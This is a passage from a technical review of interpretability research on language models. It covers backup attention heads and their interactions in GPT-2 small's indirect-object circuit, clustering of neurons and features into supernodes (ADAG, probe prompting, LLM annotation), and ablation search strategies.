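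The eleven heads do not account for the whole behaviour. With all of them ablated, about half the margin remains, and the model still prefers the correct name on 71% of prompts. Part of the reason is that other heads also compensate. Gong and colleagues calculated how much each head's output directly favours the correct name over the repeated one, before and after they ablated the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
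|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

Slightly more than half of the compensation comes from the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups. These include the two negative name movers, which probably supply some of it, since one of them (head 10.7) switches from hurting performance on the task to improving it when the name movers are missing. Measuring only the interaction between name movers and backups would miss this part of the compensation.

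### Conditional co-ablation

The table above relies on knowing the backups in advance. The method that Gong and colleagues propose, *conditional co-ablation*, searches for them. It keeps one set of heads as a group, here the three name movers, and tests every other head singly:

1. Run the intact model.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record how the output changes.
3. Ablate the three name movers together.
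4. Keep them ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn, and record how the output changes from step 3.
5. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

For n candidate heads this takes 2n + 2 runs per prompt, or 284 here, regardless of the size of the grouped set. Measuring each candidate's pairwise interaction with each name mover would take 568 runs and miss the interactions that involve two or three name movers at once. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, the full procedure took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

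The method does not score a head by its effect on the two names. It measures the size of the change across the whole vocabulary:

E = sum of p × (v − average v)² over all tokens

Here v is the change in a token's logit, p is the token's probability in the intact model, and the average is weighted by p. A head's score is its E with the name movers ablated minus its E in the intact model. Computing the score therefore doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the score doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. A head that starts pushing the model towards the wrong name can score as highly as a real backup head.

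Squaring also biases the score towards heads that were already active, although the score is meant to find dormant ones. If a head's effect grows from a to a + Δ in the same direction, its score rises by 2aΔ + Δ². Growth of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the score of a completely dormant head, but 0.11 to that of a head whose effect was already 0.5. Dividing the two values of E instead of subtracting them removes this bias.

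### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight documented backups. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
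| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |
| Ratio between the two states | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states matters more than measuring either one. However, with only eight backups among 141 candidates, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place many non-backups near the top. The growth ranking put four backups in its top eight and about six in its top 20. The ratio put all eight in the top 20, although its AUC was not significantly different from the growth score's (p = 0.064).

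A control experiment tested whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage from ablating them, the size of the change in the output, and the average layer. Replacing the name movers with these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The result therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

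For this method, leaving a doubtful head out of the group is safer than including it. Ablating only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94, but ablating all three along with four heads from outside the circuit reduced it to 0.74.

The test is partly circular, because the backup labels and the method both rely on effects measured after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and tend to copy what they attend to, but contribute little to the answer. Five heads met these criteria, including three documented backups. The growth score identified the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Circularity is thus unlikely to explain the whole result, but five heads are a small sample.

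A method without ablation did nearly as well. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers across prompts, and it had an AUC of 0.93. Much of this success reflects depth, because all eight backup heads are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the correlation method had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.909 for the growth score.

The heads selected by the method carry part of the repair, which finding the labelled heads does not by itself establish. Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers while holding a chosen set of heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.90 for the method's top eight, compared with 0.27 for random heads, whose results varied widely.

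The top eight heads are a looser substitute for the documented backups. On individual prompts, the margin after ablating the name movers and the top eight differed by 0.99 on average from the margin after ablating the name movers and the documented backups. With random heads in place of the top eight, the average difference was 1.24. On this measure, the top eight reproduce the backups' effect only slightly better than random heads do, although they do better on the model's full output distribution.

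### S-inhibition heads and the rest of the circuit

The four S-inhibition heads use information about the repeated name from earlier heads and affect what later heads attend to, so they should interact with classes on both sides. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction of each S-inhibition head with each head in four other classes, on the 1,000 prompt pairs they had used for the whole circuit. In the table, the last column adds up their pairwise results:

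| Class paired with the S-inhibition heads | Pairs | Weakest interaction | Strongest interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 12 | −0.012 | −0.167 | −0.77 |
| Induction | 16 | −0.018 | −0.503 | −2.16 |
| Previous-token | 8 | −0.004 | −0.252 | −0.56 |
| Negative name mover | 8 | +0.112 | +0.630 | +2.62 |

The interactions are negative for all 36 pairs with the earlier heads and positive for all eight pairs with the negative name movers, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The negative interactions fit serial dependence, since the earlier heads detect the repeated name and matter less when the S-inhibition heads that use their signal are missing.

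The positive interactions arise because negative name movers lose some of their harmful effect, not because of backup redundancy, which would look similar. Negative name movers harm the task, so ablating one improves the answer. Ablating head 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.25, a damage of −1.25. With S-inhibition head 8.6 already ablated, it raises the logit difference by only 0.62, a damage of −0.62. The interaction is the change between the two, +0.63. Head 10.7 has lost half its effect, just as an earlier head would, but the interaction is positive because that effect was harmful.

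A negative interaction indicates serial dependence only when both components are helpful. If one is harmful, the same dependence gives a positive interaction. A researcher can tell dependence from redundancy by checking whether each component's effect shrinks when the other is missing, which indicates dependence, or grows, which indicates redundancy.

These results also support grouping by role, because merging classes with different roles can hide interactions that cancel. If a researcher merged the three earlier classes with the negative name movers, the new group's pairwise interactions with the S-inhibition heads would sum to −0.87, although their absolute sizes sum to 6.10. Higher-order terms would change the measured total but would not reveal the two opposing sets of pairs. The interaction of −2.52 between the whole circuit and the other 118 heads may contain similar cancellation,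 but nobody has sorted those heads into roles for this task, so there are no classes to split it by.

The classes show these interactions only with suitable replacement prompts. If the replacement prompt just swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the earlier heads send much the same signal in both prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that, with such prompts, ranking heads by single ablation would leave all four induction heads outside the top 26. With prompts that contain no repeated name, one of the four, head 5.5, ranks second.

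### A backup class with little in common

The backup name movers are less uniform than the S-inhibition pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each backup interacts with the three name movers as a group. The table also gives the damage from ablating each backup before and after the name movers are gone, together with the description by Wang and colleagues:

| Backup | What the head does | Damage, name movers intact | Damage, name movers ablated | Interaction |
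|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the repeated name's second mention and lowers its logit | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
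| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the repeated name's first mention and favours it | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |

The average interaction is +0.13, but six of the eight heads fall below it, and two heads account for about four-fifths of the total. Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely respond when the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 responds most strongly, but it favours the wrong name in the intact model, so it switches from harming the task to helping it rather than from dormant to active.

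The architecture explains part of this variation. The name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, so their outputs do not change when a researcher ablates all three. The layer 10 backups can respond to the ablation of 9.6 and 9.9, and the layer 11 backups can respond to the ablation of all three. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 still qualified as backups because the 2% cut-off applied to a head's effect after the ablation, not to how much that effect grew.

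Grouping the name movers hides some detail too. Backup 10.10 has an interaction of +0.050 with name mover 9.9 alone but −0.015 with all three name movers together. By the merging rule, the terms that involve the other two must sum to −0.065, so the group's value hides a small redundancy with 9.9. The interaction of 11.2 with 9.9 alone is only +0.008, so almost all of its +0.596 interaction with the group comes from terms that involve the other two name movers.

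A head's interaction with the whole model does not show which heads it backs up. Head 10.10 has an interaction of +0.368 with everything that bypasses it, which suggests considerable redundancy. But it hardly interacts with the name movers as a group, so that redundancy must be mainly with other parts of the model.

### Why the two studies differ on the backups

Gong and colleagues treat the eight backups as a branch of the circuit that becomes active when the name movers fail, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that several of them hardly respond. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

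| | Gong and colleagues | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero | Activation from a prompt without a repeated name |
| Measure for single heads | Size of the change over the whole vocabulary | Signed change in the logit difference |
| Summary of the backups | One score for how highly they rank | A separate interaction for each head |
| Prompts | Four samples of 96, from one template | 1,000 pairs |

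The output measure is probably the most important difference. Gong and colleagues report that less than 1% of each backup's effect (measured by E) lies along the difference between the two names. The rest is other changes, such as raising both names relative to all other words. A head can therefore gain a lot of influence over the output while its effect on the logit difference stays the same, which may be what happens with 10.10.

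The replacement value may also contribute. A name mover whose output is set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream, while one given an activation from another prompt still adds a name, though usually the wrong one, and later heads may respond differently in the two cases. But when Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with average activations, activations from random positions in other prompts, and random noise, the AUC stayed between 0.961 and 0.974, so their success in ranking the backups does not depend on zero ablation. None of these replacements came from a matched prompt without a repeated name, so these tests didn't reproduce the other study's intervention.

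Ablation also changes the scale of the residual stream. Each layer normalises its input, so removing a large contribution can amplify whatever remains, and this rescaling alone may make heads appear to become active. To test this, Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors at their values from the run without ablation. The backup heads kept about 81% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling explains little of the result.

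The two sets of findings are less contradictory than they appear. A ranking score is a kind of class average, so an AUC of 0.941 is compatible with a few backups that hardly respond. Both studies also indicate substantial redundancy for the class as a whole. The interaction between name movers and backups was +0.72 under zero ablation, and the eight separate interactions in the other study add up to +1.06. These are different quantities, because only the first includes terms with several backups.

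Gong and colleagues also measured the average backup head's effect on the margin between the names. It rose from 0.046 to 0.102 when they ablated the name movers, an average interaction of +0.056, compared with +0.13 in the other study. The typical backup head therefore responds only modestly, even with a similar output measure and zero ablation. Measuring all eight heads on the same prompts with both replacement values would show whether the same two heads dominate in both cases. This would take very little computation on GPT-2 small.

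### Synergy and redundancy by role

A pair of heads can be redundant in one state of the model and dependent in another, so the average of their interaction over those states may be close to zero. Aghilar and colleagues avoid this by reporting two numbers for each pair.

One experiment used mean ablation to evaluate all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the IOI circuit. The ten were the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. Each pair's interaction has 256 values, one for each combination of intact and ablated heads among the other eight.

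What they call *synergy* is the size of the most negative I among the 256, and what they call *redundancy* is the most positive. If no value has the relevant sign, the number is zero. Among helpful components, their synergy therefore corresponds to serial dependence and their redundancy to backup redundancy. The table gives averages over the pairs for each combination of roles:

| Roles | Pairs | Most negative I (their synergy) | Most positive I (their redundancy) |
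|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | −0.383 | +0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | −0.282 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | −0.266 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0 | +0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | −0.272 | +0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | −0.200 | +0.039 |

The first three rows fit the known order of the circuit, in which the later head uses the earlier head's output. They also agree with the negative interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found between the S-inhibition heads and earlier classes, although the two studies used different replacement values. The duplicate-token and induction heads show the only clear redundancy between roles, which is expected because they detect the same repetition by separate routes. Each of these results involves only one induction head, 5.5, which interacted much more strongly than the rest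 of its class in the other study.

The paper's figures show that heads with the same role are not mainly redundant. This holds for both name movers and S-inhibition heads, and it contradicts the caption, which describes pairs within a role as dominated by redundancy. Two name movers can have a clearly negative interaction in one state and a clearly positive one in another. A single average would hide this, so the two-number format adds information here.

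Taking the extremes also has drawbacks. The most negative value may come from a state in which most of the other heads are missing, which makes it weak evidence about the intact model. Measurement noise tends to make both numbers larger. The numbers for individual pairs also don't add up to those for merged groups, because the extreme for each pair can occur in a different state. The extremes are useful for detecting that a kind of interaction exists, but not for dividing an effect among groups.

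The experiment also can't settle the question of the backup heads, because none of them was among the ten heads. Aghilar and colleagues report that restoring head 9.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in the worst state, and they connect this with documented backup behaviour. However, 9.6 is one of the three primary name movers. A simpler explanation is that 9.6 can hurt performance on the task, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating it in the intact model improves the logit difference by 0.473.

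### Evidence from other tasks and models

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. One well-understood circuit in such a model is enough to refute general claims, such as the claim that single ablations reveal every important head or that heads in one class respond alike. It cannot show how often redundancy occurs in other models, or whether their heads fall into comparable classes.

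Interactions between heads also occur in GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads on the IOI task in two ways, by corrupting them and by restoring them. The two rankings correlated at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The rankings differ only because of interactions, so interactions affect the ranking more in the larger model.

Researchers often check interpretability methods on transformers that they compile from short programs, so that they know the correct circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of them. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on those programs and fail on a trained language model.

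Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on other mechanisms in GPT-2 small. They ablated four classes of heads in turn (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt templates for each. In 11 of the 12 cases, a head's score correlated positively with the amount of repair it carried. But the average rank correlation was only 0.123, so the score is a weak guide to repair outside the case for which they developed it.

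They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on predicting the next token in a repeated random sequence. They ablated each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method. This did 22 times as much damage in Qwen2.5-7B as ablating the same four with ten random heads, and between 1.9 and 6.6 times as much in the other seven models.

This is limited evidence of backup redundancy because the comparison measures total damage without subtracting the heads' separate effects. Ten heads that matter independently would score as well as ten backups. Choosing heads by single ablation in the intact model did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, and a gradient-based method did slightly better on average across model families. The experiment shows that the method picks important heads in larger models, but not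 that those heads are redundant with the four induction heads.

There is even less evidence from specialised models. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* reports a negative interaction for a medical model, which would be consistent with MLP units that depend on the heads' output, but this is the single unreplicated measurement mentioned earlier. The paper also groups components by type rather than by known role, so it does not test whether role classes behave consistently in such models.

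The main obstacle to a stronger test is the lack of labeled heads. Gong and colleagues note that backup heads have been documented only for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so nobody can calculate a recovery score like 0.941 for a larger model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that interactions between classes of heads are easy to interpret in the IOI circuit because its heads have distinct functions. Where a function is spread across many heads, the interaction between two groups would mix several relationships, and the group labels would be much less informative.

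## Clusters of learned features

Because few attention heads have known roles, some researchers study *learned features* instead. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. A short prompt can activate thousands of features, so researchers merge those that seem to play the same role into *supernodes*. Most methods for merging features measure what each feature responds to or does on its own, not how the features interact.

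### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations through a much wider layer while keeping most of that layer's units at zero. Each unit is a feature, and the few active ones describe the model's state on that input. A *transcoder* is similar but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP. Features in a cross-layer transcoder read from one layer and can write to several later ones.

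An *attribution graph* shows how the active features produce an output on one prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, features and candidate next tokens, and each edge estimates how much one node contributes to another. Researchers make these estimates by treating the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for that prompt. In this simplified model, two features can interact only if one feeds into the other. The graph therefore leaves out compensation by backups.

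A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". The attribution graph suggests two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that graphs for prompts this short usually contain 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, and that an experienced researcher may need two hours to read one. Hand-made diagrams reduce the graph to groups of features called supernodes, such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", where "say" marks features that promote a word. One published diagram for Gemma-2-2B groups 21 of the graph's 1,182 features into five supernodes.

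### How ADAG forms clusters

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping. They used the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the method also accepts learned features. It works as follows:

1. Build an attribution graph for each prompt in a dataset. Keep neurons whose activation, multiplied by its gradient, exceeds 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.
2. Compute an input profile for each neuron, which divides its activation among the preceding tokens.
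3. Compute an output profile, which lists the neuron's contribution to each of the five logits.
4. Compare every pair of neurons on each prompt where both appear, and average the results.
5. Cluster the neurons by similarity.

The profiles cover the whole prompt because nearby words often don't explain a neuron's activation. In a test on web text, the eight preceding tokens explained it well only in the first three layers.

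For the comparison in step 4, let *a* be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles and *c* that of their output profiles. A cosine similarity is 1 for profiles that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. ADAG sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output get a similarity of zero.

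Step 5 uses *spectral clustering*, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. It places the neurons in a low-dimensional space where strongly linked neurons lie close together. It then applies k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. The researcher chooses the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues used 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a study of harmful medical advice. As the merging rule shows, a different number can change which interactions are visible.

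### Members with opposing effects

If one neuron raises the logit for "Austin" by 1 and another lowers it by 1, a cluster containing both may appear to do nothing. Arora and colleagues therefore counted the pairs within clusters whose contributions had opposite signs on every logit. The table also gives the variation in cluster size, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters | Size variation, 64 clusters |
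|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.39 |
| ADAG without normalisation | 1.3% | 11.7% | 3.05 |
| k-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | 4.16 |
| Standard spectral clustering | 20.2% | 22.5% | 7.12 |

The standard spectral baseline is weak. A size variation of 7.12 across 64 clusters means that one cluster holds roughly 80 to 90% of the neurons, so the baseline's 22.5% rate of opposing pairs is close to the rate in the whole dataset. ADAG's near-zero figures are still an improvement, but they depend on the normalisation step as well as the similarity formula. That step adjusts for how strongly each neuron is linked to the rest. Without it, the same similarities gave less even clusters and 11.7% opposing pairs.

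The measure also excludes pairs whose members oppose each other on only four of the five logits. The clusters are not sharply separated. ADAG's silhouette score, which compares similarity within and between clusters on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07 for 16 clusters and 0.19 for 64.

Putting opposing neurons in separate clusters prevents the kind of cancellation that made the separate effects of heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small sum to so little. Neurons within a cluster can still interact, because an output profile estimates a neuron's effect with everything else in place. For example, a cluster with no opposing members can contain backup redundancy. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the logit for "Austin", and later layers make up for the loss of either but not of both. Their output profiles are identical, but ablating either one leaves the logit unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by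 2.

Similar neurons can also interact in opposite ways with the rest of the model, as a1 and a2 did in the invented network of four components. Comparing their output effects would not have revealed this.

The method also misses dormant backup neurons. They are inactive in the intact model, so their attributions are near zero and step 1 removes them before clustering begins.

### Ablating and amplifying ADAG's clusters

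Arora and colleagues ablated whole clusters by setting all their neurons to zero. On the Dallas prompt, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as if it had identified the state but not its capital. Ablating most other clusters had little effect, so these changes aren't just a general result of zeroing neurons.

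The labels transferred less well to other prompts. Ablating "not[southern capitals]", a cluster that supposedly suppresses such answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. On the equivalent question about Georgia, however, the same ablation lowered "Atlanta" to 26.6%, compared with about 34% after ablating clusters with no apparent connection to Georgia.

The study of medical advice gives a harder test. The prompt describes someone in a hurry with five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. For about 150 variants of the prompt, Arora and colleagues correlated each cluster's attribution with the rate of harmful answers. They then set each cluster's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, where the rate was 28% without intervention:

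| Cluster label | Neurons | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

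Of the five clusters, only "pills safety redirect" and "ridiculous-to-introductory" behaved as their correlations predicted. Removing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them. Arora and colleagues suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" cluster supports instruction-following in general, which its label doesn't convey. Each rate comes from only 50 responses, but the changes to 0% and 56% are too large to be noise.

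These experiments show that some clusters have strong effects as wholes, but not how the members combine, because Arora and colleagues did not ablate the neurons separately. Doing so for the 13-neuron cluster would take 13 more experimental conditions.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. In their method, first posted in November 2025, they use a language model to write four or five probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", for each question. They then record where each feature in the graph activates.

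On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature in layer 20 seems to detect the word "is". Across the probes, it activates on "is", "the" and "as" just before the word "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules sort features into four roles:

- features that detect one particular word;
- features that respond to several words for one concept;
- features that are active across much of the prompt and seem to encode a relationship;
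- features that promote a word that is about to appear.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The grouping rules can be checked by hand, but they rely on when features activate rather than on how those features affect the output.

For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. By the graph's estimates, 53% of the influence from input to output passes through these features, compared with 30% for the hand-made diagram.

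To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer a question about one state with the capital of another. They suppressed the supernodes for the original state and amplified those for the new one. This succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer, and 4.2% for features chosen by influence alone. Success rates on other subjects ranged from 77.8% for books and their authors to 18.9% for paintings and their painters.

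In the 72.8% figure, a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked after a search for a suitable strength. The best single combination, at a fixed strength, succeeded for 43.6% of pairs. The random features also had a strength search and three attempts per pair, so the gap is too large to come from repeated attempts.

In three of the four subjects, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled supernodes did, although they rarely produced the new one. If ablating a supernode suppresses the right answer, that is therefore weak evidence for its label, unless ablating a matched random set suppresses the answer less.

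### Combining supernodes

Birardi and Paulo tested supernodes for the input, the intermediate step and the answer, both separately and together. For states, these are the city, the state and the capital. For books, they are the character, the book and the author. The table gives success rates at a fixed strength:

| Supernodes changed | States | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Intermediate only | 24.1% | 63.3% |
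| Answer only | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| Intermediate and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% |

The effects are clearly not additive. Changing the character's supernodes alone had a small positive effect, but adding that change to the other two reduced success from 66.7% to 5.6%. Unlike damage scores, however, success rates can hide gradual changes, because an answer either appears or doesn't. These tests also amplified features by a factor of 20, while the later search usually succeeded at factors near 2.4 or 6.9. Some of the loss may therefore come from amplifying the features too much, not from an interaction that exists in normal operation.

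These are interactions between sets of supernodes. The closest test of a whole group against some of its members comes from six attempts to redirect a question about a company's founder to Facebook. Amplifying all 67 selected features produced "Mark Zuckerberg" in some attempts. Amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never did, even at ten times the usual strength. Several features therefore had to act together, but the experiment doesn't show that all 67 were necessary. The other 57 might have been enough, and the set spans more than one concept.

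Another comparison suggests that many members of the automatic supernodes add little. When the target was Austin, the hand-made supernodes succeeded for 38 of the 49 other states with an average of four amplified features, while the automatic ones succeeded for 40 with about 97. The extra features could be irrelevant or could be backups that matter only when others are missing.

Neither ADAG nor probe prompting compares the effect of ablating a whole supernode with the sum of the effects of ablating its members one at a time, so the total interaction inside a supernode remains unknown.

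### Annotation by language models

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini, a language model, described each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features by description, assigned the rest to groups in batches, and merged or removed groups in a final pass. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features cost about five cents.

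The instructions kept features that represent a concept apart from those that promote or suppress it. This should separate some opposing effects, but it relies on descriptions instead of measured contributions to the output.

To test whether the groups were understandable, Patel and colleagues gave a language model a supernode's description and asked it to pick the one feature description out of ten that came from that supernode. It chose correctly 93.4% of the time for the automatic groups and 66.6% for groups made by people. Chance was 10%. When the automatic method saw only the top 50 features, which made its groups closer in size to the human ones, accuracy was 80.8%.

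This comparison probably favours the automatic groups, because the method forms them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. The nine wrong options came from ungrouped features. People had grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some ungrouped ones may have fitted the supernode just as well. Because none of the wrong options came from other supernodes, the test also doesn't check whether a feature belongs in one supernode or another.

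The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. This is causal evidence that the supernodes matter, but Patel and colleagues also didn't compare each supernode's effect with the effects of its members.

### Readable groups that miss the mechanism

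In arithmetic, supernodes can have readable descriptions that don't identify the mechanism. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer. Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism, while most were named after a digit or symbol in the prompt. On 20 of these graphs, the descriptions still scored 87% on the same test.

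ADAG's labels also scored well on a test of readability, in which Arora and colleagues had a language model predict each hand-made supernode's profiles from a written description. For output profiles, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.81 when a language model wrote the description and 0.65 when an expert did. The test measures how well a description matches the group's average profile, and a description could match it even if the group's members are backups for one another.

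The swap experiments and the medical prompts test the causal effects of whole groups. The swaps show that supernodes can carry information about a state or an author, and the medical prompts show that a cluster can change the model's behaviour in a direction its label doesn't suggest. Neither result shows that the group acts as a unit, because that also depends on whether its members interact with other parts of the model in the same way.

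### What happens to ungrouped features

Patel and colleagues also tried their method on MLP neurons. It grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons, which they take as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. But each graph had about 45 transcoder features and 148 neurons, because they kept more neurons to make the number of grouped units comparable (27 features and 32 neurons). Some of the gap may therefore come from including less influential neurons.

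The language model leaves a unit ungrouped if it seems noisy, irrelevant or purely grammatical. Probe prompting excludes features whose role or name is unstable across the probes. ADAG removes neurons below its threshold, then assigns every neuron left in its graph to a cluster. None of these groups include attention heads, because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed.

Supernodes therefore cover only part of the model, and a researcher has to decide what to do with the rest. If the researcher ablates supernodes but leaves ungrouped features intact, those features can compensate without appearing in the diagram. This is a realistic concern because, in GPT-2 small, heads outside the known classes supplied about half of the compensation for missing name movers.

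Putting all the ungrouped features in one extra group makes the partition complete, at least for the features in the graph, but mixes unrelated effects. Making each of these features its own group avoids the mixing but loses most of the reduction in pairs that grouping provides. In the Dallas graph, eight supernodes form 28 pairs. Adding the other 724 features as one group raises the total to 36, while adding them separately raises it to 267,546.

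### Clusters of weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) divides a model's weights instead of its activations. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, and trains them so that only a few matter on any input and the others can be ablated in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. The paper applies the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

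Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be a cluster. The clustering algorithm records which subcomponents matter at each token and merges those that often matter together. It tries to minimise the length of a description of the active clusters, including both their names and their contents. A setting, α, controls the cost of describing the contents. For two subcomponents that matter equally often, merging shortens the description if

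α < p / (1 − p) × log₂(k) / 2

where p is the probability that one matters when the other does, and k is the number of clusters. With 1,024 clusters and α set to 5, the algorithm would merge them if p is above one half.

This rule could put subcomponents that back each other up in different clusters. If either of two subcomponents is enough, the method can't mark both as unimportant, because ablating both would do damage. But it can mark only one as important, and the pressure to use as few subcomponents as possible favours this. The two would then rarely count as important together, so nothing would lead the algorithm to merge them.

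Bushnaq and colleagues used clustering only rarely, because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. They made a preliminary estimate of interactions between MLP subcomponents, based on how often two of them strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, many of the large estimated interactions were within clusters, and many others involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything.

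A good clustering would produce that pattern, but the pattern is partly built in, since both the clustering and the estimate depend on which subcomponents matter at the same time. The estimate also doesn't measure effects on the model's output, so it can't show whether ablating a cluster does more or less damage than ablating its members separately.

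## Searching from coarse groups to fine components

Researchers can also use groups temporarily to find individual components. They ablate a large group, split it if the effect is large, and otherwise set it aside without testing its members. If few components matter, this takes far fewer runs than ablating every component separately. However, it can miss components with large effects if their group has little total effect.

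### Recursive halving

The simplest procedure splits each group in two. The researcher chooses a threshold t, the smallest effect worth finding, and starts with all n components as one group:

1. Ablate the whole group and measure the damage.
2. If the damage is smaller than t in either direction, discard the group.
3. If the group has only one member, record that component as important.
4. Otherwise, split the group into halves and repeat from step 1 for each half.

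Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B matters. The first run tests all the heads. Ten rounds of halving then isolate the important one, and each round tests two halves, so the search takes 21 runs plus one for the intact model. With m important components, it takes at most

2m − 1 + 2m × log₂(n/m)

runs if m and n are powers of two. The maximum occurs when the important components are spread out. Eight scattered heads can take 127 runs, while eight that fill a single group of eight take 29.

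Another option is to divide the heads into blocks of a fixed size, test each block once, and then test every member of the blocks with large effects. The table gives the largest number of runs for each method, assuming that effects neither interact nor cancel:

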